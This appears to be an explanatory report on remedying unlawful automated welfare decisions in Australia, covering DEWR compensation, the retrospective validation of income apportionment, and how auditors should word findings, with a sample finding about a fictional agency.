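The government set aside money for further compensation in December 2025, and DEWR designed a new process for other types of cancellation. DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* lists two groups. The first group lost payments for refusing or leaving work between April 2022 and December 2025, possibly without anyone properly using the discretion. The second group had missed a requirement to get back in touch, and the computer system cancelled their payments between December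 2020 and December 2025, generally too early. Neither group covers the 985 cancellations for persistent failures.

Several features of the process respond to the Ombudsman's criticisms. In *Principles of compensation*, DEWR promises letters that say what the cancellation was for and when it happened. People can claim additional losses in the same application. A written statement will usually be enough to claim the missing income support, and claims for further financial losses of up to A$250 will usually need little evidence.

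The department will also consider non-financial loss, but defines it as personal injury or damage to reputation. Stress counts only if it is connected to an injury for which the scheme pays. The Ombudsman had given stress and trauma as examples of losses that people should be able to claim, so the new process only partly addresses the Ombudsman's criticism.

In October 2026 the department began sending batches of invitations to the people most likely to be eligible, though others can apply without one. This should bring in more claims than a notice on a website, but people still have to respond. If the response rate is close to the 15% seen in the first review, most of those affected will get nothing, however fairly the department treats the claims it receives.

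### Four ways to deal with past cases

An organisation with thousands of defective decisions can choose between several remedies, or combine them:

| Remedy | Whom it can help | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Reopen every case | Everyone whom the defect affected | Earlier losses and missing evidence |
| Sample, then reopen | People in the groups the organisation reopens | Wrong decisions in the other groups |
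| Compensation | People who receive a payment | The original decision and its place on the person's record |
| Retrospective legislation | Usually the organisation, by making past decisions lawful | The losses, unless the law also provides for payment |

Reopening every case is the best choice when each one needs human judgement and the agency can afford it. The agency should ask people for missing information before deciding their cases afresh.

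Officials can use a sample to decide which files to reopen first. Suppose the agency has no program that can find unread explanations, so officials must search each file by hand. They estimate from a sample that 600 of the 720 wrong suspensions are among the 3,000 recipients who write by post, and the other 120 are among the 9,000 who write online. At ten minutes a file, reopening the postal cases would take 500 hours and could find 83% of the wronged people. Reopening the online cases would take another 1,500 hours to find the other 120.

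The agency might reasonably start with the postal cases, but it shouldn't describe the other 9,000 as correct. It should tell those recipients about the defect and offer them a review. If the sample was small, the agency should also check whether the difference between the groups was due to chance.

Compensation is often the only remedy for losses that a new decision can't reverse, but a payment may leave a wrong suspension on someone's record, where it can count against them later. Before DEWR restarted parts of its framework in October 2026, it removed all mutual obligation failures from participants' records and lifted active suspensions. The fictional agency would need to take a similar step if its pipeline treats people more harshly after an earlier suspension.

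### Making unlawful decisions lawful afterwards

A legislature can change the law that applied when the decisions took effect, which a reviewing official usually can't do. Australia did this for income apportionment, a method the benefits agency used to work out people's earnings when it did not know exactly which fortnight the earnings belonged to. The method affected social security debts because earnings can reduce the support a person receives.

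The Office of Impact Analysis' *Resolution Approach for Income Apportionment* (2025) estimated that income apportionment might have affected 5.5 million debts worth A$4.4 billion, held by about three million people. The agencies first became aware of the problem in late 2020, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 45, 2025-26*.

Australia's Parliament passed the *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* five years later. The Department of Social Services explains that the Act validates the use of the method, and the resulting debts, from 1 July 1991 to 6 December 2020. The government will not recalculate these debts, and Services Australia (2026) warns that people may still have to repay them.

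The law also created a payment scheme for debts affected since September 2003. People have to apply, normally by 29 January 2027. TasCOSS's *Australian Government*, a notice from a Tasmanian welfare organisation, lists the amounts:

| Debt | Payment |
|---|---|
| Under A$200 | The full amount of the debt |
| A$200 to A$1,999 | A$200 |
| A$2,000 to A$4,999 | A$400 |
| A$5,000 or more | A$600 |

The average potentially affected debt was about A$800, and the payment for a debt of that size is A$200. The payment for a A$20,000 debt is A$600, or 3% of the debt. The payments depend on the size of the debt, not on how much the unlawful method changed it, so they can't show whether anyone got back what they lost. A person who accepts a payment also gives up the right to take legal action.

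The best argument for the law is the amount of work needed to recalculate the debts. At ten minutes each, 5.5 million debts would take officials over 900,000 hours, and decades-old payslips may no longer exist. The method also did not necessarily inflate every debt, so some people might owe more after a recalculation. Alongside the law, the government raised the threshold for waiving small debts, which it expected to remove or prevent about 1.2 million debts in 2025–26, according to Austaxpolicy's *Australian Government to Waive 1.2 Million Welfare Debts*.

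The objection to retrospective legislation here is that the state made the mistake and then removed people's chance to have the debt corrected under the law as it stood. Agencies that expect Parliament to validate their mistakes also have less reason to look for them early. Such legislation is easier to defend when accurate recalculation is impossible and the payments roughly match the losses. Accurate recalculation is probably impossible for many of the older debts, but the flat payments do not roughly match the losses.

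Parliament validated past use of the method in December 2025, but Services Australia still tells people that the method did not meet social security law when it was used. An auditor should likewise record both the validation and the agencies' use of an unlawful method until December 2020.

### Reporting the finding

The audit finding should list the original defect, the later review and any later correction as separate events, each with its own date. If officials at the fictional agency decide a June 2025 suspension afresh in March 2026, the auditor should not write that an official decided it in June 2025. An organisation that overwrites the first entry loses its evidence of how long the person went without money.

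The auditor should then say how the defect affected outcomes, give the sample size and the range, and explain what counted as a changed outcome.

Past cases and the control's future operation need separate conclusions rather than one overall rating of "resolved" or "unresolved", because an organisation can fix one without the other. By December 2025 DEWR had reviewed the 985 past cancellations and paid most of the people it found eligible, but cancellations for persistent failures were still paused in late October 2026. DEWR worked in a different order on cancellations for people who miss a requirement to get back in touch. It corrected how the system calculates dates and restarted those cancellations on 26 October 2026, the same month it began inviting people with old cases to claim.

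A finding about the fictional agency could read as follows, with invented dates:

> The agency's rules require a check for unread explanations before each suspension of an allowance. Between 1 January and 31 December 2025, its pipeline issued 12,000 suspensions without this check and recorded each one as checked. No official considered a case before the payment stopped. On 19 January 2026, a manager signed off 5,000 of the suspensions in ten hours, an average of 7.2 seconds each. The agency has no evidence that the manager read the recipients' explanations, and the auditor does not treat the sign-offs as new decisions. The auditor ran a random sample of 300 suspensions through a working check, which held 18 of them. This suggests that about 720 of the 12,000 should not have gone out when they did (95% interval roughly 460 to 1,110), though an official might still have suspended some of these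 allowances after reading the explanation. The defect remains unresolved. The agency should run the working check on all 12,000 cases, have an official make a newly dated decision in each case where it finds an explanation, restore any money it owes, tell the recipients what happened, and invite them to claim further losses. The agency repaired the checker on 2 February 2026. It then held all 60 of the auditor's test cases with unread explanations, so with 95% confidence it misses fewer than 5% of cases like these. The pipeline can still record a check that did not run, and the agency should correct this before it relies on those records.
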